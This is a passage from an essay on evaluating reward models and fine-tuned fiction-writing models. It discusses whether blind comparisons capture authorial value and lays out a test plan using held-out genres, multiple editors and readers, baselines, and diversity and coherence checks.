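Even a perfect result in these tests would not satisfy Harry Collins and Martin Kusch, whose love letter example came up in connection with rubrics. They distinguish actions that can be done the same way every time, such as stamping forms, from actions that can't, such as writing love letters. Someone who sends the same tender page to a hundred people has not written a hundred love letters, however good the page is. Whether a page counts as a love letter depends on who is writing to whom, and on what people at the time would recognise as sincere. Because people keep revising their idea of a real letter to exclude formulas, no fixed standard could capture what makes such letters valuable.

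The natural reply is that readers' choices are still predictable. In *LitBench*, reward models trained on older Reddit votes predicted 78% of later ones, and trained writers often preferred a fine-tuned model's imitations of famous authors without knowing who had written them. If a model can predict what people will choose and then write it, the objection seems to matter little in practice.

The reply is right about the text, but the argument is partly about the author and the occasion. A blind comparison deliberately removes both, so it can't measure any value that depends on them. That is most of the value of a love letter, but probably much less of the value of a magazine story, since most readers know only the author's name. Still, a reader may feel differently about the boat story if she believes that the writer once sold a dead father's boat. A developer could measure this effect by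 telling half the readers who wrote each story and comparing their choices with the other half's.

The claim that standards move in response to imitation is easier to test, and the evidence for it so far is weak. The Reddit reward models and the citation model were both trained on older judgements and still predicted newer ones well. But most of the writers in those datasets were people with no reason to imitate the reward model. A stronger test will come when a model fills a forum or a slush pile with stories that meet last year's standard. If Collins and Kusch are right, the reward model's accuracy should then fall faster than in earlier years.

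### A test plan

The developer should set aside some genres before training begins. If the editor ranks literary stories about families, for example, the developer could collect 200 pairs each of comic stories, crime stories and fairy tales, and use them only for testing. With 200 pairs per genre, the margin of error is about seven percentage points, compared with 30 for WritingPreferenceBench's Chinese poems. Three editors not involved in the training should judge each pair. How often one of them agrees with the other two roughly indicates the highest score a reward model could reasonably reach. If they agree 75% of the time, a reward model that scores 70% is doing well.

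The test should also run the same pairs through a general-purpose reward model and a rule that always picks the shorter story. If the rule does as well as the reward model trained on the editor's choices, that model has learned very little from them. A reward model trained on a few thousand comic stories would show how much examples from the genre help, as the models trained on all fields did for research papers.

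For the writing model, the developer needs about 200 new prompts and a story from both the reference model and the trained model for each. A few readers should judge many stories, rather than many readers judging a few, because extra opinions on the same stories provide little evidence about how the model writes in general. Nobody should edit the stories or discard the bad ones. Readers see both stories in full, in random order, without being told who or what wrote them. Some of the pairs should include a story by a person, so that the developer learns whether the trained model is good or merely better than it was before training.

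Three groups should judge these pairs, and their results should stay separate:

- the editor whose choices trained the model
- at least three other editors for each pair
- at least five ordinary readers for each pair

If only the editor who trained the model prefers its new stories, the model has learned her personal taste. If other editors agree with her but ordinary readers don't, the developer has to decide whom the stories are for, and Coyne would say the developer should have decided that before hiring anyone. The experts should choose the story they would rather publish, without a list of criteria.

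Comparing stories in pairs can't reveal a loss of variety. If the model ends every story on a line of dialogue about an object, each story may still win its comparison. The developer should therefore generate about 50 stories for each of 20 prompts and measure how alike they are. Jiang and colleagues ran a similar test with 100 prompts. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same prompt had an average similarity above 0.8, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for answers to unrelated prompts.

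That comparison makes the models look more repetitive than they may be. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that any two answers to the same prompt will be alike because they are about the same thing, and that the study had no human answers to compare. They also found that changing the prompt reliably increased variety. The developer should therefore collect stories by different people for the same 20 prompts, which Reddit's forum already provides, and compare the trained model's stories with theirs and with the reference model's. The developer should also try a prompt that asks for variety before concluding that training has destroyed it.

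A variety score can rise because the stories have become incoherent. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* reports that raising the randomness of Zephyr's sampling made its stories much less predictable, and that one of them contradicted itself about whether a river existed. An editor should therefore read ten stories from each model in one sitting and say which set she would rather print as an anthology. Reading them together will also show her whether the model has learned restraint or only repeats one way of showing it, such as a quiet ending.
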